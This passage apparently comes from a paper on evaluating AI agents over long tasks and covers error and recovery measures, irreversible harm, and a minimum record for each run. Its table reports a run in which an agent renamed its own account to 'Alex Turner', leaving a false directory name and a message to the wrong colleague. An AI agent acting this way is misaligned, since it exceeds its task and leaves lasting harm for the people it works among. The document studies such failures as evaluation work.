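The objection is a good reason to measure harm separately, but it doesn't justify ignoring recovery. The expected-loss calculation adds a loss for each new error and for every step spent in error, and recovery doesn't subtract any of it. Irreversible harm needs its own count, which later sound work can't reduce. For most long tasks, a sensible report would give the probability of terminal failure by the deadline, the share of all planned steps that are sound, the number of errors and the amount of irreversible harm.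 For work that can't tolerate any error, it would also give the time to the first error.

### A minimum record for each run

Evaluators can choose between measures later if they keep enough data to calculate all of them. Wang and colleagues propose a minimal record of the task, attempt, budget, software versions and harness settings, along with how long the run lasted and how it ended. Measuring recovery also requires recording the changes of state within the run. The table shows such a record for the run in which an agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner".

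| Item | What to record | The renamed-account run |
|---|---|---|
| State labels | each change between sound, in error and failed for good, with the rule for each label and who applied it | sound at first; in error from the rename; no recovery |
| Times | when each change happened, in steps and in minutes | 98 agent actions in 22 minutes |
| Type of ending | success, terminal failure, safe stop, exhausted budget, or a stop by the harness or operator | exhausted budget, with nothing cloned |
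| External help | each correction, hint, restart or approval from a person or another system | no correction; 81 automatic prompts to continue |
| Budget rule | the limit, whether the agent knew it, and how the analysis treats a run that reaches it | a failure if the server had to be running within the budget |
| Lasting effects | changes outside the run that remain at the end, and their severity | a false name in the directory and a message to the wrong colleague |

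A record of an agent's changes of state can be short. Agent A makes about seven errors in 1,000 steps and recovers from about six of them within that time, so its record would take about 15 lines. Finding the changes in the log takes the most work. If evaluators also keep the full log, other people can check the labels or apply a different definition of recovery.

Times matter because a count of errors means little without knowing how much work the agent did. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. The four manufacturers ranked differently by number of reports than by reports per mile. One manufacturer's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the change was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for clustering, in the form of extra variation between months. For agents, the equivalent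 of mileage could be steps, tool calls or hours of work.

External help needs to be recorded separately, or the agent gets credit for other people's corrections. If a supervisor ends half of A's error episodes, the average of 50 steps describes the agent and supervisor together, and the episodes would last longer without the supervisor. Because people tend to step in when a run is going badly, it is safer to treat help as a separate way for an episode to end than as censoring.

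Before seeing the results, evaluators should decide how to count runs that exhaust their budget. Bouke's audit found that most safety evaluations don't separate exhausted budgets from failures. When agent A's runs stop at step 1,000, 6% have failed for good and another 31% are in error but could still recover. Its failure rate is therefore 6% or 38% (after rounding), depending on whether the evaluator counts the unfinished error episodes as failures. For agent B, the same choice changes the rate only from 79% to 80%.
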